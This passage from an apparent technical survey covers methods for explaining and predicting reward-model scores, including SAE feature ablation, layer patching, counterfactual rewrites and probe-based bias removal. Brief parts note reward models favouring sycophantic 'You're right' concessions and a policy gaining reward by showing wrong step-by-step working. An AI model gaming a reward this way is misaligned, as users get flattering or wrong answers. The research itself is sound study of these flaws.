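*SteerRM* checked a contrast ranking more thoroughly by ablating its top features in six Llama-based reward models. GPT-4.1 mini wrote 500 pairs of answers with the same words, one version in Markdown and the other in plain text. To rank the features, the researchers divided each feature's average difference in strength between the versions by a measure of how much that difference varied from pair to pair, after rescaling both. Because the wording is the same, this ranking is less open to confounding than one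 based on chosen and rejected responses. But it needs enough pairs, because only three of the top ten features found with 50 pairs matched those found with 500, and six matched with 100 pairs.

Zeroing the top ten features raised accuracy by an average of 7.3 points on the hard comparisons of RM-Bench, where the incorrect response has the more elaborate style. It lowered accuracy by 5.1 points on the easy ones, where the correct response has the more elaborate style, and by 1.0 point where the styles match. A smaller bonus for formatting would produce this pattern. The six models averaged 42 points higher on easy comparisons than on hard ones before the ablation and 30 points higher afterwards, so the ten features account for less than a third of the gap. Some of the rest may come from length.

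The ablation method adds some uncertainty. The researchers replaced each activation vector with the decoder's output, which removes the reconstruction error as well as the ten features. In the layers they used, reconstruction alone changed the reward by 0.65 to 1.14 on ordinary chat queries. Subtracting only each feature's contribution, f_i d_i, from the original activation would have avoided this.

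Their transfer experiment also shows how poorly a feature's activity can predict the size of its effect. All six reward models used the same public dictionary, so the researchers could zero a Skywork model's ten highest-ranked features in the Tulu 3 reward model. This lowered easy accuracy from 91.9% to 54.2%, while zeroing Tulu's own top ten had lowered it only to 86.4%. The activity ranking for Tulu had evidently left features with much larger effects out of its top ten. Zeroing the Skywork features also lowered accuracy by 10 points where the styles match, so those features affected more than Tulu's formatting bonus.

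A ranking should also beat a random choice of features. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a study of robot control, compares several activity rankings with a baseline of randomly chosen features that are active on the task. Requiring them to be active makes the baseline fair, because most features in a large dictionary are inactive on any given input, and zeroing an inactive feature has no effect. For a reward model, one could ablate ten random features of similar strength and see whether the scores change as much as when the top-ranked features are ablated.

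### Attribution and patching in whole layers

In April 2026, Nadaf compared attribution with patching in two 8-billion-parameter reward models, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 and ArmoRM. Each model has 32 layers, and each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP block, which processes each token separately. The final vector is the sum of the starting vector and the 64 block outputs, so multiplying each output by w_r divides the reward among the blocks. This applies the alignment measure from above to blocks instead of SAE features, without using gradients. It has the same limitation in early layers, and it ignores the final normalisation.

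On about 695 RewardBench pairs per model, late layers contributed most by this measure. The last MLP block was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of 200 pairs in each category for which Nadaf reports the ranking. He then patched individual blocks, rerunning the model on a pair's preferred response with one block's output replaced by its output from the other response. For a Skywork helpfulness pair, the largest attributions (5.60, 1.90 and 0.91) all came from the last three MLP blocks, but the largest patching effects came from the first two MLP blocks (30.31 and 11.53) and the first attention block (6.09). On a correctness pair, patching had the largest effects in the attention blocks of layers 9, 11 and 14.

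Nadaf summarised the disagreement with rank correlations, which are 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. They averaged −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM, and he concludes that linear attribution does not predict causal importance. The evidence for this is limited because each average covers only three of the 695 pairs, one from each of three categories. The six individual correlations range from −0.445 to +0.125. Attribution takes about 10 seconds per pair, but patching all 64 blocks takes about 30 minutes, so patching every pair would take about two weeks.

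The large effects of early layers are also hard to interpret. Every later layer depends on the output of the first ones, so disrupting an early block disrupts everything after it. If the swap removed only what distinguishes the two responses, the reward should change by roughly the margin between them. The average margin on Skywork's helpfulness pairs was 6.4, and the effect of the first MLP block was nearly five times that. Nadaf's library copies activations position by position, so the twentieth token of one response receives the activation of the twentieth token of the other, which may be a different word. The library can flag such cases by checking how far a patched activation lies from normal ones.

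Nadaf attributes the near-zero effects of the late blocks to redundancy, with parallel paths making up for the missing block. That cannot apply to the last MLP block, because only a normalisation and the reward head come after it. If its output at the last token changed by 5.60 along w_r, the reward should have moved. Another possible explanation is that the patching procedure copies only as many positions as the shorter response has. When the preferred response is longer, its last token keeps its original activation, and the head computes the reward from that token alone. A swap in the last MLP block then has no effect on the reward, and swaps in the blocks just before it have little. Some of the disagreement between attribution and patching may therefore come from how Nadaf lined up the two responses.

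His correlations are also for whole blocks, not SAE features, and removing a block's output is a far larger change than removing one feature. The gap he found is a good reason to test attributions by intervention, but it doesn't show that feature rankings fail in the same way.

### When one feature can stand in for another

Attribution and ablation can disagree even when both are free of error. Suppose that a reward model gives refusals credit for declining the request (feature a) and for explaining the danger (feature b), but that either is enough for full credit:

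r = min(1, a + b)

In these responses a = b = 1, so the reward is 1. Integrated gradients raises both features together from zero. The reward increases until each feature reaches 0.5 and then stays flat, so the gradient for each feature is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. Each feature therefore gets a credit of 0.5, and the credits add up to the reward. Ablating either feature alone changes nothing, because the other still supplies the full reward, but ablating both lowers the reward by 1.

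Suppose a new kind of response declines without explanation, so that a = 1 and b = 0. Its reward is 1. Someone who adds up the credits from integrated gradients predicts 0.5. Someone who ablated each feature, found no effect and dropped both predicts 0. The ablation was correct, and the run with b set to zero even produced the right score for this response. The mistake was to conclude that a has no effect at all, when the ablation showed only that removing a has no effect while b is present.

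Now suppose that full credit requires both features, so that r = a × b. The table compares the two cases for a = b = 1.

| | Either is enough: min(1, a + b) | Both are needed: a × b |
|---|---|---|
| Reward with both present | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, credit for each | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Loss from ablating one | 0 | 1 |
| Loss from ablating both | 1 | 1 |
| Reward when only one is present | 1 | 0 |

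Integrated gradients gives the features the same credits in both cases, although a response with only one of the features scores 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. Ablating one feature at a time distinguishes the two cases, but in the second, each ablation lowers the reward from 1 to 0, so the losses add up to 2, more than the whole reward. No single number per feature predicts the scores of all the combinations.

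Zhang and Wang found that attribution patching closely matches single ablation for SAE features, but both methods can miss redundant features. If the score is min(1, a + b) and a = b = 1, the gradient is zero for both features, and ablating either one alone leaves the score unchanged. Both methods therefore rank the two features last, even though setting both to zero would lower the score from 1 to 0. Zhang and Wang's correction for curvature also treats one component at a time, and they note that patching several components together adds interaction terms.

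Unfamiliar responses are likely to separate features that were always active together in training. For example, if every refusal in the training pairs both declined and explained, a policy may later do one without the other. Researchers can prepare by ablating features in pairs as well as singly, and by repeating the ablations on responses where one feature is present without the other. A list of 32 features has 496 pairs, which is manageable, but a dictionary of 16,384 has about 134 million, so the shortlist has to come from a ranking method that needs less computation. Single ablation is a poor choice for this because two features that can replace each other both score zero, whereas integrated gradients would keep both.

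## Predicting scores by writing and rewriting responses

Researchers can use a ranked feature to predict how the reward model will score a new response on which the feature should be active. Suppose a feature labelled "polite closing" ranks high, and ablating it lowered the reward by 0.9 on average in the responses where researchers found it. They write two answers to a new prompt that differ only in the closing, and predict that the politer one will score 0.9 higher. If the reward model then gives the politer answer 3.5 and the other 2.0, the prediction had the right direction, but the effect was 0.6 larger than expected.

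Ablation can then show how much of the difference depends on the feature. If setting the feature to zero in the more polite answer lowers the reward from 3.5 to 2.6, it accounts for 0.9 of the 1.5-point difference. The other 0.6 comes from something else the closing changed, such as an exclamation mark or the length.

### Five features of a GPT-J reward model

In the LessWrong forum post *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, Riggs and Brinkmann (2024) ran tests of this sort on a 7-billion-parameter reward model built on the open language model GPT-J and trained on pairs from HH-RLHF. They fitted a separate SAE with about 32,000 features at each of six layers, from layer 2 to layer 20. To find the features that mattered, they scored about 155,000 pairs and kept the 2,000 with the widest margins. They used integrated gradients with four steps to roughly estimate every feature's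 effect on the reward, then ablated only the 300 features with the largest estimates. This takes about a hundredth of the runs needed to ablate all 32,000.

They then guessed what some of the surviving features represented and wrote short responses to check. One feature was active on "I don't know". In a chosen response from the dataset, removing the feature raised the reward from 4.79 to 6.02. The rejected response, on which the feature was inactive, kept its score. If the feature represents "I don't know", a new response saying this should also score badly. On a prompt where "I don't know" was the intended answer, it received −7.19, less than both "Paris is the capital of France" and a "yo mama" joke. Punctuation also affected the score, so the feature did not explain the whole difference.

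Another feature lowered the reward for repeated text. Setting it to zero removed only part of the penalty, so Riggs and Brinkmann looked for others and found one that was active on punctuation after a repetition. The two features' directions had a low cosine similarity, 0.14, but random directions in a space of 4,000 dimensions typically have about 0.016, so the two are clearly related. Ablating both brought three of the four test answers to about the same score. Over five questions and four wordings, ablation had its largest effect on exact repeats, a small effect on paraphrases and none on control responses, as the label predicts. But a gap remained even after the researchers ablated the next few features too.

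The reward model also penalised web addresses. Separate features with very similar directions were active on "https", the slashes, the dots, and "com" or "org". Responses with made-up addresses scored below an unrelated fact about Paris, and ablating the top five of these features didn't eliminate the difference.

Two groups of features raised the reward. One was active on "No problem!", but only after a "Thank you". Riggs and Brinkmann added "Thank you. No problem!" before or after the correct answer to a question about the capital of France, and the reward rose. Ablating the four relevant features returned the reward to that of the plain answer in only two of twelve padded versions. The other group was active on "You're right" and "I stand corrected". The reward was much higher when the assistant said it was wrong and the user was right, both on the capital question and on questions about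 Huck Finn, the largest mammal and the number of planets. Ablating three features removed part of this increase.

In all five examples, the reward moved in the direction the label implied, but in most of them ablation explained only part of the change. Riggs and Brinkmann suspect that an SAE splits one property into several features, as it evidently did with web addresses. The rest of the change could also come from the reconstruction error or from layers without an SAE. Whatever the cause, adding up the effects of the known features would have underestimated the change.

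The five successes don't establish a success rate, because the researchers picked features that looked interesting. They also failed to write responses that confirmed their guesses about features active on film titles and famous names. They worked informally, adjusting the responses while looking at the scores. They searched the 2,000 pairs with the widest margins, about 1% of the dataset, so they could have missed a feature that matters mostly in close comparisons. Their own prompts were under 100 tokens long, so they didn't test long conversations.

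### The argument over odd test responses

In the comments, a reader called nostalgebraist counted phrases in the HH-RLHF training data. Among pairs where "https://" appears in only one response, that response was rejected 940 times and chosen 199 times. For "I don't know", it was rejected 230 times and chosen 165 times. Both penalties therefore fit most of the pairs, but predicting that the response with the phrase loses would be wrong on 17% of the pairs for "https://" and 42% for "I don't know". Nostalgebraist wanted to know how the reward model scores these exceptions. It might score them wrongly. Other features might outweigh the penalty, or the penalising feature might stay inactive because it depends on more than the phrase. The SAE might also have failed to learn the features that matter for those pairs.

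The counts also suggest roughly how large the penalties should be. If the phrase were the only relevant difference between the responses, the Bradley-Terry margin that best fits 230 losses and 165 wins would be log(230/165), or 0.33. For web addresses it would be 1.55. In the published example, removing the "I don't know" feature changed the reward by 1.23, nearly four times the margin estimated from the counts. The feature had an especially large effect in that example, and it may respond to evasive answers more widely. Someone without access to the network could have used the counts to predict the sign of both penalties, but not their size.

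Nostalgebraist's main objection was that the test responses were unrealistic. Hardly any chatbot would thank itself and then say "No problem!", so a high score for such a response might show only that the reward model is fragile under distribution shift. Its judgements of responses that a chatbot would plausibly write might be more reasonable and depend on other properties.

Riggs agreed that this was probably right for the thank-you case. As far as he knew, the assistant in the dataset only said such things after the user had thanked it, though he hadn't checked. He also blamed the reward model, because HH-RLHF is inconsistent, GPT-J is a weak base model, and the reward model separates chosen from rejected responses poorly. Its average margin was 1.04 over the whole dataset and 1.36 without the first 20,000 pairs, which it wasn't trained on. Taken at face value, these figures imply an average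 margin of about −1.1 on those 20,000 pairs, meaning that the model scored the rejected responses higher on average. Another reader asked whether preference learning is really this crude, and Riggs answered that he would be very surprised if the reward model behind ChatGPT had the same faults.

The objection is sound for conclusions about ordinary responses, but odd responses are the right test for predicting scores on unseen response types. The thank-you feature came from ordinary pairs in which the user says thanks and the assistant replies. Someone who knew this could have predicted that an assistant would gain reward by writing both the thanks and the reply, and it did. This is the closest the study comes to a correct prediction about an unseen type, though someone would need to search the training pairs for the phrase to confirm that the type is unseen. Web addresses and "I don't know"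 are not unseen, since hundreds of pairs contain them.

Another commenter asked whether SAEs had added anything. People at AI companies already read high-scoring responses, notice that they are longer or contain more thanks, and then test whether lengthening an answer or adding thanks raises its score. They found the preference for length this way. Riggs conceded that his method was unlikely to find a reward model's faults on its own. He thought it could do better than reading when someone already has two responses and doesn't know why one scores higher, because the SAE lists the features that differ between them. It can also reveal the side effects of an edit. For example, shortening an answer may remove its final punctuation, which has its own effect on the score, and the feature list would show this.

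Neither side had run the comparison. Riggs's argument is plausible for separating the causes of a known difference, such as the effect of punctuation in his own "I don't know" test, but weaker for finding the property in the first place. Several later methods do both using only text, and they give an idea of how much an account based on features would have to add.

### Rewriting one property at a time

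*Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) starts from a list of 15 properties, including clarity, harmlessness, assertiveness and verbosity. For each property, GPT-4o rewrites one of two responses that the reward model has compared, making the preferred one worse in that respect or the other one better. It does this by finding the words relevant to the property and rewriting the text around them. If the rewrite reverses the reward model's preference, it is a counterfactual; if not, it is a semifactual.

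Purposeful rewrites change a reward model's preferences far more often than random ones. On comparisons about harmlessness, Jiang and colleagues found at least one counterfactual (a rewrite that changes the preference) for both responses in 69% of cases, compared with 22% when GPT-4o made 15 random changes. The rates were 80% and 21% on helpfulness, but only 33% and 4% on HelpSteer2, a dataset with much longer responses.

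A property's preference flip rate is the share of comparisons in which changing that property reverses the preference. Jiang and colleagues could partly check this measure because two of their three reward models had the same architecture but different training data, and only the newer one had been trained on the harmlessness comparisons. When they made preferred responses worse, the newer model reversed its preference most often after changes to harmlessness, sensitivity, neutrality and whether the response avoided the question. Its ranking of the 15 properties had a correlation of only 0.16 with the older model's ranking and 0.10 with the third model's. The rankings from the two models without harmlessness training had a correlation of 0.68.

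A flip rate depends on the margin as well as on the property. A rewrite that lowers the reward by 1.0 reverses a preference with a margin of 0.8 but not one with a margin of 1.2. So a property can have a high flip rate in a dataset of close comparisons and a low one elsewhere, even if it always changes the reward by the same amount. The changes in reward are more useful for prediction. Some of them had the wrong sign. In one example, the newer model correctly preferred a response that avoided giving betting advice on dog fights, but the response's reward rose when GPT-4o made it disrespectful to the user. Jiang and colleagues found that two 8-billion-parameter reward models also preferred disrespectful rewrites.

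Any of these changes could come from something that GPT-4o altered by accident. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the problem with a property that shouldn't matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos to reviews that did and asked GPT-4o to change only the opening, but it also corrected the typos.

To correct for this, the researchers rewrite the response a second time to restore the original property. They then compare the two rewrites and leave out the original. The table shows the rewards for two reviews.

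| Original review | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel, has typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 |
| Starts with a consonant, no typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the first review's score by 2.0 points. The two rewrites have the same score because GPT-4o corrected the typos in both. Over the whole dataset, the estimate from double rewriting stayed near zero however many typos Reber and colleagues added, while the estimate from a single rewrite moved further from zero as they added more.

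The accidental changes cancel if they are equally likely in both directions of rewriting and if their effect on the reward simply adds to that of the property. The first condition can easily fail. Suppose GPT-4o inserts a list whenever it makes an answer more helpful, but never when it makes one less helpful. If lists earn 0.5 points, the estimate for helpfulness will be 0.5 too high even after two rewrites. To check whether the changes cancel, Reber and colleagues suggest varying how closely an unrelated property goes along with the target property in the data, as in the experiment with typos, and seeing whether the estimate moves. They also recommend reading the rewrites and adjusting the instruction, though they note that judging a rewrite's quality remains subjective. The method is cheap enough to repeat, at about $60 for two rewrites of 25,000 film reviews.

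In well-known reward models, double rewriting gave much smaller effects for length than a simple comparison of long and short responses. Reber and colleagues suggest that the famous preference for length may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. If so, the rule that longer responses score higher can predict scores well for ordinary responses but poorly for unusual ones. Longer answers tend to be better in other ways, so they often score higher, but lengthening a given answer would raise its score less than the rule implies. In an unfamiliar type of response, length may not come with the qualities that usually accompany it, and then the effect measured by rewriting is the better guide.

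The result is an average over many responses, and it depends on the reward model and the instruction. The effect of adding a property to responses that lack it can differ from the effect of removing it from those that have it. Reber and colleagues estimate the two effects separately, and a prediction about a new response should use the estimate that matches the planned change.

Researchers can also have a language model write both versions from scratch. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes testing a reward model for a bias towards the word "AI", using 1,000 HH-RLHF prompts it had not seen in training. For each prompt, GPT-4.1 mini wrote two responses with similar content, one with the word and one without. The average reward was 5.84 with the word and 5.23 without, and the response with the word scored higher in 76.9% of pairs. GPT-4.1 mini wrote both versions, so its general habits should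 affect both scores alike. Four other families of reward models, including SARM, tended to prefer the version without the word, so the preference came from the tested reward model and not from a general advantage of the responses that mention AI.

### Looking for properties nobody listed

All of these rewriting tests need someone to name the property first. For very short answers, researchers can instead score every possible answer. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies, about 128,000 for Llama 3 and 256,000 for Gemma, as an answer to the question about the greatest thing ever. This study found the contrast between "Love" and "Freedom".

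The two models differed even more in their lowest scores than in their highest. The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence, while the Llama-based model gave its lowest mostly to fragments of computer code. The Llama-based model also gave "homosexuals" its second-lowest score. Christian and colleagues think that words for groups of people appear mostly in the rejected or unsafe examples of harmlessness data, so training lowers the scores of the words themselves. Someone who expected low scores only for hostile text would mispredict the score of an answer that names such a group neutrally.

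In most of the models, positive words scored higher when the question asked for the greatest thing, and negative words scored higher when it asked for the worst. Common words also scored higher than rare ones. After controlling for positive or negative meaning, frequency still had a significant effect in five of the ten models on the "greatest" question and in eight on the "worst" question. Like the perplexity effect that Clymer and colleagues found, the frequency effect seems to be a remnant of pretraining, where common words are more probable.

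They also compared the models with people on a website where more than 12,000 visitors had made 1.8 million choices between things, people and concepts. The average rank correlation between a model and the human ranking was 0.29, which means they put about 65% of the pairs of items in the same order. Between two models it was 0.55, or about 78% of pairs. Visitors ranked "Universe" first, while the models ranked it 320th on average. Visitors ranked "Black people" about 200th, while the models ranked it about 6,600th of roughly 7,500. The visitors are unlikely to be a representative sample, and they saw pictures with the names, so some of the disagreement may not come from flaws in the models.

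An exhaustive search tests every answer of a given length, so it finds strange results that random sampling or a researcher's guesses could miss. But it measures scores rather than predicting them, and it becomes impossible after the first word or two, since a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 16 billion two-token answers. A word's score on its own may also differ from what the word adds to a paragraph, because the rest of the paragraph changes the activation vector that the reward head takes as input.

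*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, listed for ICML 2026) uses a language model to guess a reward model's biases on full-length responses. The language model proposes candidate biases in plain language and refines them over repeated rounds. This method recovered known biases and found new ones. It showed that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open-weight reward model, often wrongly gave higher scores to responses with redundant spaces and to responses with made-up content. The paper also gives evidence that refining candidates gradually works better than generating many at once and keeping the best.

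People rarely think to test properties like redundant spaces, so this result weakens the case for SAEs as a source of ideas.

### Training a model to write the explanations

In *RewardExplainer* (September 2026), He, Wu and colleagues train a language model to name the properties itself. It reads a prompt, the response a given reward model scored higher and the one it scored lower. It then writes short descriptions of behaviour that might explain the difference, such as "Uses bullet points or labels for clarity". The paper calls these descriptions mechanisms, although they are based only on the text and don't describe anything inside the reward model.

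The explainer is first trained to imitate mechanisms that GPT-4o wrote for 4,825 response pairs. It then generates several candidate mechanisms for each of 4,000 further pairs, and another language model tests each candidate by rewriting the responses. The add test introduces the behaviour into the lower-scoring response, which should raise the reward. The remove test takes the behaviour out of the higher-scoring response, which should lower it. Candidates that pass both tests become preferred outputs, and an equal number of the others become rejected outputs. DPO then trains the explainer on these preferred and rejected outputs, so the reward model's scores determine which mechanisms it learns to write.

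He and colleagues ran the final evaluation on 300 pairs that the explainer had not seen, with three mechanisms per pair. The table gives the share of mechanisms that passed both tests when the explainer was Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters. For the contrastive explanations, GPT-4o chose three of Jiang and colleagues' 15 properties for each pair.

| Reward model | Contrastive explanations | GPT-4o | Explainer before DPO | Explainer after DPO |
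|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 | 21.1% | 35.6% | 32.3% | 48.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 23.1% | 35.0% | 27.1% | 41.4% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 19.2% | 38.1% | 38.0% | 42.9% |

Feedback from the reward model improves the explainer. Before DPO, the explainer was no better than GPT-4o on any of the three reward models, but afterwards it was better on all three. He and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds on RM-Mistral-7B, where the lead is smallest. The explainer beat GPT-4o by 5.6 to 6.8 points, and every confidence interval excluded zero.

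Even so, more than half of the explainer's mechanisms failed at least one test. The tests are also lenient, because any change in the right direction counts as a pass, however small. If each rewrite moved the reward up or down at random, 25% of mechanisms would pass both tests. Surprisingly, the contrastive explanations did worse than that. One likely reason is that the failures seem to include mechanisms that were never tested. He and colleagues first have a language model check whether the behaviour really distinguishes the two responses, and only mechanisms that pass this check should be tested with rewrites. Yet the explainer's 48.4% pass rate is 436 of 900, and 900 is the full number of mechanisms. The comparison also puts Jiang and colleagues' list at a disadvantage, because its broad terms, such as "clarity", were meant to cover many pairs and not to describe one.

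Requiring a mechanism to pass both tests gives some protection against accidental changes. He and colleagues compare each rewrite with its original, the same single-rewrite comparison that gave misleading results in the vowel test. If the rewriter also happens to improve the text, the reward is more likely to rise, which makes the add test easier to pass and the remove test harder. On FsfairX, 65% of the mechanisms passed the add test and 59% passed the remove test, which is consistent with a small effect of this kind.

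Some accidental changes help in both tests. In one published example, the prompt asks why cattle can fly, and the mechanism is answering directly before giving context. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to a muddled response raised its reward from 0.297 to 3.031. The addition made the response more direct, but it also corrected the false premise, which the original had left in doubt. In the remove test, the rewriter kept the facts the same but moved the correction to the end of its paragraph, and the reward fell from 7.062 to 5.750. Directness therefore probably matters, but less than the first result suggests.

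In other examples, the effect of a change depends on what else is in the response. Asked how many legs a MacBook has, one response said that it is a laptop and has none, and another said that it typically has four. Adding a description of a laptop's physical structure to the second response raised its reward by 5.734, but removing the description from the first lowered its reward by only 0.688. The first response lost little because other parts of it still showed that a laptop has no legs. Predicting either effect from the average of the two would give an error of about 2.5 points.

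Knowing the mechanisms can also help predict scores that are undeserved. For the equation 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, the higher-scoring response worked through several steps to v = 24, and the lower-scoring one gave only v = 4. Both are wrong, since the correct answer is −1. Removing the step-by-step explanation lowered the first response's reward by 3.586, and adding one to the second raised its reward by 1.312. Someone who knew that the reward model favored step-by-step explanations could have predicted that a policy would earn more reward by showing its working, even when the working is wrong.

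He and colleagues also used the explainer to look for such faults. They kept mechanisms that passed both tests on pairs where the reward model disagreed with people, and grouped them into a few biases, including padding, polished wording and precise statements of uncertainty. They added these biases to rejected responses and fine-tuned the reward model on the resulting data. RM-Mistral-7B's accuracy on a test of reward hacking rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. The same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so about 2.5 points of the 8.5-point gain came from the targeted examples and the rest from further training.

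### Whether the test responses were unseen

He and colleagues call their 300 test pairs unseen because the explainer had not trained on them. The pairs come from the same preference collections as its training data, chiefly UltraFeedback, and they do not report searching the three reward models' own training data for these pairs. The rewrites also stay as close as possible to ordinary responses. By the definition used here, RewardExplainer's 48% is therefore a result about familiar response types.

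Unlike in a prediction test, the explainer also knows which response scored higher before it writes anything, and the add and remove tests apply each mechanism only to the pair it came from. The 92% "preference prediction accuracy" that He and colleagues report on FsfairX means that a second language model could usually tell which of the two responses a given mechanism described. It doesn't show that anyone could predict which response in a new pair would score higher.

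A list of general mechanisms would be easier to apply to new types of response. For RM-Mistral-7B, He and colleagues combined the mechanisms from 100 pairs into 15 general ones, such as visible structure, ordered steps and a closing summary. Like a list of SAE features, these could be used to predict how the model scores, say, headings in a poem. But the list includes both a preference for plain answers with little extra commentary and an occasional preference for extra explanation that adds little information. Both may be true of different prompts. The list alone can't be used to predict the score of a new kind of response that is longer than it needs to be, because it doesn't include weights or specify when each preference applies.

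## Testing whether a feature's effect carries over to other kinds of response

A preference measured on one kind of text helps predict scores on another only if it works the same way there. To check this with a transfer test, researchers find a direction in activation space using one kind of text, then score a different kind before and after removing that direction from the reward model. If a direction that represents length in maths answers works the same way in essays, removing it should change the rewards of long essays relative to short ones. The edit to one of SARM's weights was a small transfer test, because the researchers chose the feature using one benchmark and measured the change on another.

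### Finding a direction and removing it

The direction in these tests often comes from a probe. To build a difference-of-means probe, researchers collect last-token activation vectors for examples that have a property (h⁺) and for examples that lack it (h⁻), subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to length 1:

p = (mean h⁺ − mean h⁻) / ‖mean h⁺ − mean h⁻‖

Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a probe requires someone to name the property and supply labelled examples. In return, a few hundred examples are enough and there is nothing to train. To remove the direction, researchers subtract each vector's component along it:

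h_null = h − α (p · h) p

The constant α sets the strength, and α = 1 removes the component completely.

Suppose activation vectors have only two entries. Long answers average (4, 5) and short ones (1, 1), so the difference is (3, 4). Dividing this by its length, 5, gives p = (0.6, 0.8). The reward head's weights are (2, 1). A long, wrong answer has the vector (5, 2.5) and a reward of 12.5, while a short, correct one has the vector (3, −1) and a reward of 5.0. Their components along p are 5.0 and 1.0. Subtracting these components leaves (2, −1.5) and (2.4, −1.8), whose rewards are 2.5 and 3.0, so the short, correct answer now scores higher.

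With a linear reward head, changing the head's weights gives the same rewards as editing the vectors. The new weights are w_r − α (w_r · p) p, or (0.8, −0.6) in the example, which give rewards of 2.5 and 3.0 on the original vectors. The head's weight on the direction, w_r · p, is 2.0 for every text, and only the component p · h varies. So if a removal works on maths answers but fails on essays, it must be because p · h does not track length in essays. Long essays may have no higher p · h than short ones, or another property, such as formality, may also affect it.

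Removal can also weaken a useful signal. If the first entry of the vector tracked correctness, the original head would add 2.0 to the reward for each unit increase in that entry, while the edited head would add only 0.8.

### Length, hedging and position in five reward models

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) used this method on five reward models. Three are Skywork-Reward-V2 models, built on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 0.6B. The fourth is a Llama-based model from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), and the fifth is an older, smaller model built on Microsoft's DeBERTa.

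To study length, they had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answer problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions. For each question they kept one correct answer (171 words on average) and one incorrect answer (184 words), then had the same model write a longer version of the correct answer (477 words). They fitted the probe to the long and short correct answers. If length has no effect, a reward model should choose the correct answer over the incorrect one equally often whether the correct answer is short or long.

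| Reward model | Short correct answer, before | Long correct answer, before | Short correct answer, after | Long correct answer, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 78.9% | 75.9% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 84.5% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 81.9% | 75.5% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 75.3% | 69.8% |

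DeBERTa performed at chance when the answers had similar lengths, so its 83.7% accuracy on long correct answers came almost entirely from a preference for length. The four newer models had the opposite bias and often chose a short wrong answer over a long correct one. Fein and colleagues suggest that developers overcorrected when they curated training data to remove the preference for long answers. Removing the direction narrowed the gap in every model, though only from 7.5 to 5.5 points in the Llama-based Skywork model. However, the long answers are padded rewrites, so the direction may represent padding more than word count. Answers that are long because they contain more information would have a higher word count without more padding.

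To test hedging, the researchers used four sets of questions with known answers and put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before some of the answers. When only the correct answer was hedged, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. After the removal, no model lost more than 1.8 points, and two gained slightly.

The remaining preference for direct answers depended on whether the reward model could answer the question. On average across models and datasets, when the reward model ranked the unhedged answers correctly, it preferred the direct version of the correct answer 92% of the time before the removal and 65% after. On questions it got wrong, the figure fell from 81% to 40%. This is close to what a developer would want, since a hedge is appropriate when the model is likely to be wrong.

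The right strength of removal varies between models. In another test, the researchers added a statement of low, medium or high confidence to each answer. They then measured the correlation between the confidence level that received the highest reward and whether the reward model had the question right. Fully removing the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in the Qwen3 8B model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in the Llama-based Skywork model. Half-strength removal left the Skywork model's correlation unchanged. Stronger removal (α = 1.5) reduced the correlation to about zero in both models.

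The results for position were weaker. All five reward models were more accurate when the correct option appeared in certain positions in a list. On multiple-choice maths questions, removal reduced the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions from 27.7 to 4.3 points for DeBERTa, but only from 17.2 to 16.0 for the Qwen3 0.6B model.

### Tests on RewardBench 2, AlpacaEval and GSM8K

The length probe comes entirely from maths answers, so its strictest transfer test is on RewardBench 2, where responses are more varied. There, the removal cut the rank correlation between DeBERTa's rewards and response length from 0.61 to 0.07. In the newer models, where the removal should take away a length penalty, the correlation rose as expected, but the increase was clear only in the AllenAI model (0.37 to 0.44). In the other three, the correlation rose by between 0.01 and 0.04.

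The same figures show that a correctly measured effect can still lead to a wrong prediction. Longer responses scored higher on RewardBench 2 in all five models, even before the removal. The newer models penalise long maths answers, and from that penalty alone one would have expected lower scores. The penalty seems to have carried over, but other things that accompany length, perhaps including quality, outweighed it.

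The effect of hedging also carried over. The researchers collected the 257 RewardBench 2 comparisons where removing the hedging direction changed which response a reward model preferred. GPT-5.1 then rated how much uncertainty each response expressed, from 1 to 10, without being told which response was which. The newly preferred responses averaged 3.29, compared with 2.40 for the previously preferred ones. The difference is small but very unlikely to be due to chance.

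Removing the directions barely changed general accuracy. The five models averaged 70.1% on RewardBench 2 before any change, 70.1% without the hedging direction, and 69.3% without length, position or a combination of directions. Fein and colleagues had set a tolerance of five points, which is generous given that the top five models on the leaderboard differ by about that much. Stable accuracy doesn't show that a correction carried over to the new text, because removing a direction that has no effect there would also leave accuracy unchanged.

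The researchers used new probes for best-of-64 selection. On AlpacaEval, a collection of open-ended instructions, they fitted a length probe to the longest and shortest responses to 293 prompts and tested it on 512 other prompts. The average size of the correlation between length and reward within the 64 responses to a prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04. On GSM8K, they fitted a length probe on 512 questions and tested it on 807 others. The correlation fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and the share of selected answers that were correct rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

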